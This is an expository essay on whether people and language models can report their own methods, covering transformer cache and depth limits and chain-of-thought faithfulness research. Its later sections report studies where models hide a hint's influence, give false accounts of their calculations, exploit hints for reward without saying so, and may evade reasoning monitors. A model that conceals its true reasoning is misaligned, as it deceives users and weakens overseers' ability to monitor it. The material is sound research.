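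Brain surgery has produced a more extreme kind of confabulation. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested an epilepsy patient whose surgeon had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which produced his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then picked out matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had actually picked the shovel to match the snow, which the left half of his brain hadn't seen. The case shows that a person can explain his own action without any sense that he is guessing, but it doesn't show that ordinary explanations work this way, since most people's brains have this connection intact.

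### Using a method before being able to report it

Most of these experiments test how accurately people report their reasons and what influenced them. The claim about neural networks is about strategies, which should be easier to report because many of them consist of steps.

Even so, people can use a strategy without being able to report it. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1935 experiment in which people solved a long series of anagrams, all scrambled in the same simple order. When an anagram had several solutions, people tended to give the one that fitted the pattern, but they didn't report noticing a pattern. They did notice the pattern when the scrambles were more complicated. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the simple pattern let people solve the anagrams so fast that no intermediate steps reached short-term memory.

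Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998) studied how children discover a strategy by giving German second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 and take it away again, or see that the fives cancel and answer 18. The researchers timed every answer and asked after each problem how the child had solved it. Nearly nine in ten children began answering too quickly to have done the sums while still saying that they had added and subtracted. They reported the shortcut only later. Some may have known about it but thought it was cheating, or lacked the words for it. Still, the fact that they used the shortcut before reporting it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people find better strategies by consulting a record of their old ones.

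Adults have the opposite problem with simple sums, because they have done so many that there may be few steps left to report. In 1996 Jo-Anne LeFevre, Greg Sadesky and Jeffrey Bisanz asked university students how they had solved single-digit additions. The students said they had remembered many of the answers but had worked others out, for instance by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. They were slower on the problems they said they had worked out, which is good evidence that their reports contained real information about method.

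The reports are also easy to influence. Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft found in 2001 that adults' descriptions of how they did simple arithmetic changed depending on whether the instructions favoured remembering or calculating. Ericsson and Simon had warned that people may give the kind of answer an experimenter tells them is expected.

General descriptions of a method are also hard to interpret. Suppose someone solves fifty problems and an experimenter then asks, "How did you do these?" Ericsson and Simon list several ways she might answer. She might know her procedure and state it, generalise from the few problems she remembers, or quickly redo one and describe that. She might also describe how a sensible person ought to solve such problems, which may be unrelated to what she did. All four answers could sound the same. If she got faster over the fifty problems, even an honest description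 based on the last few may not match the method she started with.

### Weighing things up

Choices between options with several features fall between arithmetic and the stocking experiment. Someone choosing a flat has to weigh the rent against the size and the commute. She might consider these one by one, but she is unlikely to put a number on how much each matters to her.

Adam Morris and colleagues tested whether people know how much weight they give to each feature of the options they choose between. Participants made many choices, and the team used mathematical models to infer each person's weights from those choices. They then compared the weights with what participants said about themselves, a design that researchers have since adapted for language models. People were fairly accurate on average. They were also more accurate than informed observers, which is the comparison Nisbett and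 Wilson asked for.

Differences in method can explain why these results differ from those of the job-applicant experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about features that people were deliberately comparing, over many choices, and scored each person's report against that person's behaviour. Nisbett and Bellows asked about influences that people may never have considered, such as whether they expected to meet the applicant, and compared averages across a group. A group average can't show whether one woman knew that the spilled coffee had bothered her more than it bothered others. However, a participant who makes many similar choices could also learn how much weight she gives each feature by watching what she picks. Her report would then be accurate without direct access to how she was choosing.

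### Putting a new insight into words

In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) recorded 189 people thinking aloud as they discovered and reused methods for solving matchstick problems. Each problem is a false equation in Roman numerals that the solver must make true by moving one stick. In IV = III + III, for example, moving the I to the other side of the V gives VI = III + III. Other problems require changing a plus or equals sign, which people find much harder to think of.

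Participants had up to four minutes for each of five problems. One group's problems all needed the same kind of move, while the other group's each needed a different kind. The first group's estimated success rate rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the last, while the second group's stayed between 32% and 39%. People in the first group had evidently learned something they could use again, since after solving one problem they solved 84% of the rest, compared with 44% in the second group.

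People in both groups also mentioned about two fewer possible moves on the first problem they solved than on the problems they had failed before it. If the same kind of problem came up again, they narrowed their search further and began to say what kind of problem it was. Such remarks rose from 0.3% of all their remarks on the first success to 2.1% on later ones, but stayed near zero in the group whose problems kept changing.

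Even 2.1% is very low. But nobody had asked these people to name the type of problem, and one remark might be enough to guide a whole solution, so the figure doesn't measure how many of them could have named it. An AI model also did the labelling, with the researchers checking a sample, and a few mistakes could noticeably change the figure for such a rare category. Still, the timing matches what was seen in children's arithmetic. People seem to find a method first and become able to describe it as they use it again.

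Nasvytis and Fan conclude that insights which transfer to new problems become easier to report, even if it remains hard to explain where they came from. Putting a method into words may help people keep it, teach it or notice when it doesn't apply, even if words played no part in discovering it.

People's explicit record of their own thinking is therefore partial, and they reconstruct some of it when asked. It is most reliable for slow, serial steps that pass through short-term memory. The student from the first section who lost a carried digit could report it because she had been holding that digit in mind, and her report was good enough to make her change methods. She could not have reported how she knew that 8 times 5 is 40. A fair test of a language model should hold it to this human standard rather than expect a perfect log. It should also separate questions about steps from questions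 about causes, because people are much better at reporting steps.

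## What does a language model retain of its earlier computation?

A transformer's architecture lets it carry over results from earlier tokens, but later computation can access less of what the network stores than a reader might expect from the word "record".

### What the key-value cache contains

A feed-forward classifier keeps nothing between images, and a recurrent network has to filter information as it arrives so that it fits in the hidden state. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that a transformer can delay this filtering. It stores something for every token and later selects from what it has stored.

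A language model stores part of its earlier computation in the key-value cache. At each layer, the network computes three vectors from a token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query determines what kind of earlier information the token draws on. The key determines which later queries match the token, and the value is the information those later tokens receive when they match. The network uses the query once and keeps the key and value in the cache.

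Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, calculate the size of this store for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each of its 34 layers keeps 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value, or 136 kilobytes per token in total. A twenty-turn conversation fills more than 100 megabytes, although the text alone would fit in a few kilobytes.

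Even so, the cache is incomplete. The residual stream in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 numbers, and no single layer's key and value can preserve all of them. Of the model's 34 layers, 29 use sliding-window attention, which covers only recent text. Information from further back can still pass through those layers by way of the tokens in between, but only the other five layers can look it up directly.

### A result formed at layer 40

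Suppose a model with 80 layers is multiplying 48 by 25 and, like the student in the first section, gets 1,100. Layer 40 first adds the result to the residual stream on a token we'll call token 1. Layer 41 then computes its key and value from that stream and stores them in the cache. On token 2, layer 41 can read the result, but layers 1 to 40 can't, because each layer reads only its own part of the cache, and theirs were computed from token 1's stream before it contained the result.

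In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that a network computing layer ℓ on token t can read the output of layer ℓ′ on an earlier token t′ only if ℓ′ < ℓ. They call the stored states "depth-frozen".

Now suppose the network goes on to evaluate its answer without writing anything about it, and that each further step takes ten layers. (Ten is an invented figure.)

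| Token | New result | Output of layer | Lowest layer that can read it on the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product is 1,100 | 40 | 41 |
| 2 | That seems low | 50 | 51 |
| 3 | A carried digit went missing | 60 | 61 |
| 4 | Another method would be better | 70 | 71 |
| 5 | Multiply by 100 and divide by 4 | 80 | None |

The output of layer 80 never enters the cache, because there is no layer above to store it. It affects later computation only through the token the model selects. The extra tokens didn't help, because the network could have done all five steps on token 1, where layers 41 to 80 were also available. Adding tokens lets the network store more results, but it doesn't add layers for building one result on another.

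The model can get around this by writing its result down. If it writes "1,100 is too low", those words enter at the first layer, and all 80 layers can work on them at the next token. But the words carry much less information than the internal state did. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while one token's residual stream in Gemma 3 4B takes up about 41,000 bits. Alternatively, the model can recompute 1,100 at every later token, which uses the same 40 layers each time.

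*information flow in transformers*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, explains that networks are built this way to make training faster. During training the whole text is known in advance, so the computer can run layer 1 on every token at once, then layer 2 on every token, and so on. If layer 1 on token 2 needed the output of layer 80 on token 1, the computer would have to finish token 1 first, and training would lose most of its speed. When the model generates text, it has to produce one token at a time anyway, so the restriction gains nothing.

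### How much the limit matters

Mozer and colleagues argue that the limit affects any task that requires updating a state step by step, which they write as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where the new state s_t depends on the previous state and the newest input x_t. Keeping track of whether a method is working has this form. If a transformer makes these updates internally, one at a time, it has to compute each new state in a later layer than the one before, until it runs out of layers.

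One of their examples is a conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash about a man called Fred, who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model treated the bank as a river bank, but when asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it said this was highly likely. An earlier experiment on Gemma 2 9B suggests how this can happen. At the word "bank", the shallow layers represented a mixture of both meanings, and the deeper layers represented the river meaning. The shallow layers on later tokens had no access to the deeper layers' result, so they started again from the ambiguous word.

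The mechanism is plausible, but the conversation does not clearly illustrate it, because the model had already written "river bank" in its first answer and so the decision was available to every layer as text. Mozer and colleagues also say that newer models are much less susceptible to this error.

A transformer can sometimes avoid working through a long series of steps one at a time. To find out whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, a person might go through it digit by digit and update the answer each time. A transformer can instead work out the answer for pairs of digits in one layer, combine the pairs into fours in the next, and so on. A string of 1,000 digits then needs about ten layers instead of 1,000 successive updates. This works only when the updates can be grouped and combined in this way, and training may never find a solution that is possible in theory.

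Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), of Google DeepMind, quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the longest chain of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can complete between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, they calculate that the chain has at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds just 20 operations, so a long conversation gives the network hardly any more room to think about its own thoughts between tokens.

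### Does only the text carry over?

A language model that uses a cache can draw on states from its earlier computation as well as on the text. People often say, however, that a model starts afresh with every token and has only the text to go on. In a forum discussion of the elephant poem that Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to explain, one writer argued that the states behind the poem were gone by the time the model explained it, apart from whatever clues the words gave. The writer later withdrew this claim, acknowledging that it was wrong for models that use a cache.

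On nostalgebraist's account, a transformer is like a function that runs once per word and has a series of memory blocks, one for each layer. During each run, it goes through the blocks in order, writing to each one and then reading that block's entries for all the words so far. Early in a run, it can read only results that took little computation to produce but has many layers left to develop them, while late in a run it can read heavily processed results but has few layers left to use them. Throughout, it reads the results of earlier computation as well as earlier words.

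The forum writer Janus goes further, concluding from the same wiring that it is a mistake to say that language models *cannot*, in principle, introspect on what they were doing at earlier tokens. Information can travel up the layers and along the tokens in any order, so there are many routes between two points. For example, 184,756 routes go up ten layers and along ten tokens. However, the number of routes doesn't measure how much distinct information travels along them. None of them leads downwards, either, so Janus's argument is compatible with everything Mozer and colleagues say about depth.

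The best argument for the answer "only the text" is that the cache is dispensable. Qasim and colleagues deleted it from six small models and recomputed everything from scratch, and each model produced exactly the same next 30 tokens. The models always chose the most probable token, so chance could not affect the comparison. The outputs matched because a transformer uses fixed weights to compute each layer's keys and values from the residual stream, which starts out containing only the tokens. The tokens and weights therefore determine everything in the cache, so keeping it saves time but adds no information.

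This is correct, but it concerns how earlier results are stored, while the dispute is about whether later computation can access them. Layer 41 on token 2 reads the result that layer 40 produced on token 1, whether the computer stored that result or recomputed it. Similarly, if someone could restore a woman's brain to its state this morning and replay her day exactly, the replay would reproduce her memories too, but that wouldn't mean she had no memory of the day.

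Recomputation does not rule out privileged access either. Rebuilding the activations requires the model's weights as well as the text, so a researcher who rebuilds them is using more than the model's inputs and outputs.

Because a language model's activations can be recomputed from the text, they can't hold a private record that is independent of it. Apart from small rounding differences, the only random step in running a model is the choice of each token, so a model can't pick a random number and remember it without writing it down. Its activations might represent a number, but the same text would produce the same number every time.

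It also means that the cache does not show who wrote the text. *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, a speculative forum post, points out that a model's activations are the same whether it is generating a passage or reading it back, and that no component distinguishes the two. If someone pastes a stranger's poem into a conversation as though the model had written it, the model's cache for the poem will be exactly what it would have been if the model had written it. The model might detect that the words were improbable, but the cache holds no separate record of whether the model wrote them.

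### A record that nothing has to consult

None of this shows that a model uses its cache as a record of its thinking. In the fishing story, the computation at a later token may well use the settled meaning of "bank" to continue the sentence sensibly, but this uses the earlier result as information about Fred. To use it as information about its own thinking, the network would need to represent something like "I settled on the river early, on thin evidence". The architecture doesn't supply this second-order representation, though it doesn't prevent training from producing one.

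The cache preserves order, since every entry belongs to a particular token and layer. But it has nothing like the labels in Metacat's trace, which marked one event as a snag and another as a new rule. For a network to treat a stored result as a failed attempt, some layer has to compute that it failed and add this to the stream, within the usual limit on depth. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith described this gap between knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that models can access such knowledge, since a model became much more likely to report an injected concept that remained only in its cache.

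Models can also fail to use a record that is in their input. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". Its reasoning text shows that it chose 42, but it answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Mozer and colleagues say that the chosen number was still part of the model's input, so neither missing storage nor missing layers can explain the mistake. A single conversation doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model uses a record just because the record is available.

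### Networks in which results can return

Several newer designs change how much of the later computation can use a result. Many of them are called recurrent, which makes them easy to confuse. A looped transformer runs each token through the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2 3B, an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice, as if it had 44. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times.

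Looping adds depth, but the depth is still limited. Each pass has its own cache, so the first pass on a new token can't read what the second pass worked out on the previous one. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, and the model did worse. If the 80-layer model in the example ran its layers twice, it would have room for eight more ten-layer steps and then run out again. Mozer and colleagues make the same point about any number of loops.

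Looping may also reduce how much of the thinking appears in the text. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) prove that a looped transformer can carry out certain step-by-step computations while dividing the number of tokens it writes by the number of loops. With ten loops, it would write only every tenth state. Their proof concerns a network they designed by hand, and they conjecture that it is relevant to real models.

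That possibility became controversial in September 2026, after The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes safety researchers' concern that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses looping but notes that there is no official confirmation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did say that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

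A network escapes the limit only if results can pass from one token to the next without moving up a layer. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) probably makes the smallest change that allows this. Each layer computes its stored keys and values from its output, instead of from its input as in an ordinary transformer, so layer 40 on token 2 can read what layer 40 produced on token 1. A running judgement could then stay at layer 40 for as long as it was needed. In tests of models with 300 million parameters, a 6-layer version predicted text slightly better than an ordinary 24-layer transformer.

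Wang and colleagues' network combines the top layer's output on one token with the token it has just selected, and feeds the combination into the bottom layer. In the multiplication example, layer 1 on the next token would receive a version of everything layer 80 had produced, including any uncertainty not expressed in the text. The network also keeps its ordinary cache. The network in *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also gives each token access to the outputs of individual layers on the previous token.

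Feedback of this kind makes training difficult because it prevents the computer from processing all the tokens at once. Wang and colleagues trained mostly in the ordinary way. Late in training, they introduced feedback by running the whole text through the network two or three times, giving each run the results of the previous one. With at most two runs, the network became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training. Using three runs for just 3% of the training batches kept it stable. Their billion-parameter models roughly matched ordinary ones trained on 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning.

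So a network could have much better access to its own earlier thinking than today's transformers do, but people would probably have worse access to it. At present, a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through text that a person can read. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the amount of computation between readable tokens has grown slowly in open-weight models, mostly in line with the number of layers. They warn that full-bandwidth designs could increase it enormously and want developers to publish the figure for each model.

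### When the conversation ends

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare language models with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on Anthropic's evidence that Claude has something like a shared mental workspace. One difference they stress is that loops between brain regions sustain the brain's activity, whereas a transformer computes in one direction and only in response to input. At first sight, they write, a transformer lacks the kind of loop a system would need to model its own processes.

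They also give two reasons why the difference may be smaller than it looks. Successive layers can do serial work, such as the steps of a mental sum, much as a brain does over successive moments. And each token a model produces becomes input for the next, which forms a loop for as long as the model keeps writing. This loop through text may be enough for reasoning about strategy, as pencil and paper would have been for the student. Dehaene and Naccache also have in mind the brain's activity at rest, but that matters more to their question about consciousness than to this one.

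Their other objection is that a model has no lasting episodic memory, because a conversation does not change its weights. This objection matters more for strategy. SCADS, the program that learned better ways to add, depended on traces of its earlier runs, and Nelson and Narens's student needed some memory of which study methods had worked before. A language model might discover halfway through a conversation that a method keeps failing, and use that discovery until the end. But the next conversation begins with the same weights and an empty cache, so the model on its own has only what it learned in training.

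Information can also disappear before a conversation is over. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a model's sense of time must be very unlike ours, since past tokens are equally available to attention regardless of age. That is less true of a model like Gemma 3 4B, where most layers attend only to recent text. Kahn describes another technique, Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of the tokens in between. If the discarded tokens contained the reason for abandoning a method, the model may be unable to recover it.

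Software can make up for some of this by saving text and loading it into a later conversation. A short summary restores only what it mentions, while a complete transcript lets the same model rebuild its cache by processing the text again. If the developer has changed the weights in the meantime, the new model will compute different activations from the transcript, and recovering the old ones would require running the old model.

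## When a model shows or explains its method, is that the method it used?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it can answer first and explain its method when someone asks. The multiplying student writes out her reasoning when she works on paper, and explains it afterwards when a teacher asks how she got the answer. Her written work may have helped her reach the answer, but her later explanation could not have, so it will be accurate only if she still has some information about her method or guesses well.

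A correct answer doesn't reveal the method behind it. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical outputs for the same inputs while computing them in radically different ways. To check a model's account of its method, researchers have to look inside the network or interfere with its work.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds two-digit numbers. They broke its activations into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and worked out which features fed into which others. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel lines of computation.

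One line of computation deals with rough size. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for a sum near 92. The other line deals only with last digits. It uses what amounts to a memorised addition table to get a sum ending in 5 from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The network then combines the two results and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The traced computation never carries a 1 from one column to the next.

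The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. The explanation was half right at best, since the model had combined the 6 and the 9 but had not carried anything.

The mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition from different material. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry digits, and it learned to produce similar explanations. It learned to add by predicting numbers in all kinds of text, as training adjusted its weights to improve those predictions. Much of that text doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature that combines 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the end time of an observation in an astronomical table, or the year in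 a journal citation. In one citation, the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

The model's key-value cache still held results from the addition when it wrote its explanation, so the error was not obviously due to a lack of storage. But training had taught the model to imitate a schoolbook explanation very well, and it could do so without using those results. A stranger would have given the same explanation, so by Nisbett and Wilson's test the explanation is not evidence of self-knowledge.

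The swap from 1995 to 1998 is important evidence, because finding the steps of a method inside a network doesn't show that the network follows them. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to write a number N in another base B and report the digit at position D. The textbook method is to divide N by B to the power of D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B:

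digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The networks got 99.8% of the answers right on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training. At the token for D, the digit position, a simple readout called a linear probe could almost perfectly recover B^D and the quotient N / B^D, which the textbook method computes. Darade and Thorat then replaced what this token passes to the answer with what the same token had passed in a different problem. If the other problem had a different N or B, the answer never changed. If it had a different D, the answer almost always became the other problem's answer. A quotient depends on N and B, so the token can't have been passing a quotient along that route. The networks contained the textbook values but sent only the digit position to the answer.

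### Reasoning that later tokens depend on

Written reasoning is more plausibly an explicit record of the method, because it can be part of the method. The model can use what it has written in all its later computation.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their written reasoning by adding sentences to it. The researchers asked three open-weight models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where Einstein appeared in more than 99% of answers. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it had to leave Einstein out. The sentence gave either a mild reason, that propagandists had co-opted his name, or an absurd one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The models carried on as if the sentence were their own, which makes sense given that a transformer's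 cache doesn't record who wrote the text. Across the 50 lists, the item that had almost always appeared was now in only 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason.

So these models do use their written reasoning. Hao and colleagues then asked for an explanation afterwards: why didn't you mention Einstein?

| Model | Gave the inserted reason when it was mild | Gave the inserted reason when it was absurd |
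|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The rest of the time, the models mostly gave another reason, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields. Their explanations usually left out the real cause, even though it was written plainly in their own reasoning text. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, partly because activation patterns associated with deception and flattery were strongly active while the models wrote these explanations. Concealment would explain why the models mentioned the absurd reason less often than the mild one. But so would a simpler tendency to give the kinds of explanations people usually give, since few people would explain a list of scientists by saying that they hate humans.

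### How written reasoning can fail as a record

A model's written reasoning may include steps it didn't use and leave out steps it did. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the written reasoning of Claude models to see whether the answers would change. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the effect varied substantially from task to task.

Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it solved math problems. When the model wrote out a calculation involving the square root of 0.64, it did compute the square root of 64. It couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423, but it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of calculation and concluded that it was probably guessing. In a third case, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was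 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, but wrote its solution as if it had calculated the cosine first.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Tracing the computation behind an answer is slow and requires access to the model's activations, so researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

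Miles Turpin and colleagues published the first well-known result of this kind in 2023. In one version, they gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option on a new question too, and justified their choice by reasoning about the question, without mentioning the pattern. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues compare this to the confident but mistaken reasons people gave in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments.

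In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added hints to exam questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or one hidden in the question's metadata, and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training that rewarded the models for their final answers improved these rates only modestly. When such training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

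These two models were not typical. Young repeated the test with the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models and found that acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied with the type of hint. In earlier work, Young had applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean very little.

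Many systems show users a final answer without the full reasoning behind it, and the answer may leave out influences that the reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. Only the final answer mentioned it in 0.5%. The study searched the reasoning for keywords, so some of these mentions may not acknowledge the hint's influence, but the final answer was still clearly the worse record.

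### Hints that a model has to work out

The newest figures, from October 2026, suggest that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all now have successors. For each model, they chose science questions it could usually answer correctly and put a wrong answer in the metadata around each question.

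All eleven models sometimes followed this simple hint, often without mentioning it. A model might have chosen the same wrong option by chance, so the researchers subtracted how often it chose that option without a hint. After this correction, the rate at which models followed the hint without mentioning it ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 38 for GPT-5.5.

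In the harder version, the model had to calculate the hint. For example, it had to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which points to option C. Silent following fell close to zero for most models, and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation.

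This supports an argument that Scott Emmons and colleagues made in 2025 after testing Gemini models. If a model can't do a calculation within a forward pass, it has to do it in the text, where someone can read it. A model that only needs to justify an answer it already has doesn't have to write out the calculation that produced it. The depth limit described in the previous section leads to the same prediction.

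But the limit can't be the whole explanation. Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much less accurately each model worked out the hints when it had to answer immediately. When the hint was a remainder calculated from the product of two large numbers, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell by at most 12 percentage points, so it could usually have followed the hint silently. This task is easier than it looks, because the last two digits of each number are enough to find the remainder. Models usually wrote the calculation down even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect this is a habit from training, and warn that a developer could remove it by training a model against a system that monitors its reasoning.

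They also studied how training affected OLMo-3, an open-weight model whose developers had published several intermediate versions. An early version, trained to imitate example answers, often disclosed that it was following a hint. It would write that its calculation gave C but the metadata listed B, and that it would go with B without being sure why. The next version, trained further on preferences between answers, followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to write a new derivation that led to the hinted answer. The share of hint-following answers that hid the hint's influence rose from 43% to 57%. This is a single family of models, but it shows that a model can become less likely to disclose a hint's influence even as it learns to follow hints less often.

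The experiment doesn't show why a model ignored a complicated hint. The model may have failed to work it out, or it may have become less willing to use the hint once it had to reason about it openly. Either would make the reasoning look more faithful.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Planted hints test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer, but not whether the written steps contributed to that answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, September 2026) examined the second question with two-digit multiplication on three fairly small open-weight models.

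The researchers told the models to use long multiplication. For the student's problem, 48 × 25, that means writing 48 × 5 = 240 and 48 × 20 = 960, then adding them to get 1,200. To test whether a model was adding the numbers it had written, they altered one of them partway through. If they changed 240 to 243, for example, a model that used its written steps would write 1,203. If it still wrote 1,200, the researchers classed the answer as recalled directly, without using the working. They then trained a probe to predict the result of this test from the model's activations just before it wrote the sum, and applied the probe to new problems. Across the study's tasks, the probes were right 83% to 91% of the time.

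They also checked whether the written steps were coherent, meaning that the two products really did add up to the stated answer.

| Model | Coherent steps, used | Coherent steps, answer recalled | Incoherent steps, used | Incoherent steps, answer recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 23.6% | 7.9% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 7.9% | 26.2% | 53.7% |

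In nearly 30% of the cases where Qwen3-8B produced coherent working, the working had played no part in the answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the figure was more than 20%. A reader could not have identified these cases from the working alone. Llama 3.1 8B tended to fail in the opposite way. The probe indicated that its answer came from the products it had written, but the written sum was wrong.

The figures are probably less precise than they look. "Recalled" covers every case in which the sum didn't follow the altered number. A model that noticed 243 was wrong and corrected it without saying so would also have written 1,200, and that is closer to good checking than to recall. Llama's incoherent steps may just be bad addition rather than a false account of its method. Models can also memorise two-digit products, so they often don't need the written steps. Together with the results for complicated hints,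 this suggests that a chain of thought is a better record of how a model solves hard problems than easy ones.

The same study tested questions that need an intermediate fact, such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" In 32% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning named an intermediate person whom the probe couldn't find in the model's activations. On questions with planted hints, Llama and Gemma acknowledged the hint in only 23% to 29% of the cases where the probe indicated that the hint had influenced them. Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make their reasoning match their computation more closely.

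### What would show that an explanation used the real cause?

Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that a hint that changed a model's answer may also have influenced the model's later explanation, even if the explanation doesn't mention it. The computation behind the explanation may have used the hint without naming it, perhaps to settle on a convincing justification, or it may not have used the hint at all. The transcript would look the same either way, so reading more transcripts can't show which happened.

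Eftekharizadeh found that three small models rarely mentioned a hint that had strongly influenced their answers. The hint, placed before each of 2,116 questions, was a sentence claiming that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. It made the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When they then had to complete the sentence "Why did you choose (X)? Because", they credited the expert in 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of cases.

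To find out whether the explanation used the hint, researchers have to look inside the network, and there too the usual evidence can mislead. They might find that a few components account for most of the hint's effect on the explanation. They might copy activations from the moment of answering into the moment of explaining and see the explanation shift. Or they might train a probe that can recover the hint. Eftekharizadeh objects that all of these results can occur even if the content of the hint makes no difference. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, and almost any foreign activations will disturb a computation. Each result therefore needs a control that matches the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the hint in question. Only the difference counts:

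specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from a run with the original hint, the explanation shifted by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a run with a different hint shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the copying itself.

Probes did better at first, recovering the hint almost perfectly in all three models. In one model, altering the activations along the direction the probe found shifted the explanation more than altering them along a random direction. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the hint labels scrambled, so that the new direction could not represent the hints. Altering the activations along this direction still produced 61% to 76% of the effect. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real intervention and the control had changed its activations by different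 amounts, which could account for the result.

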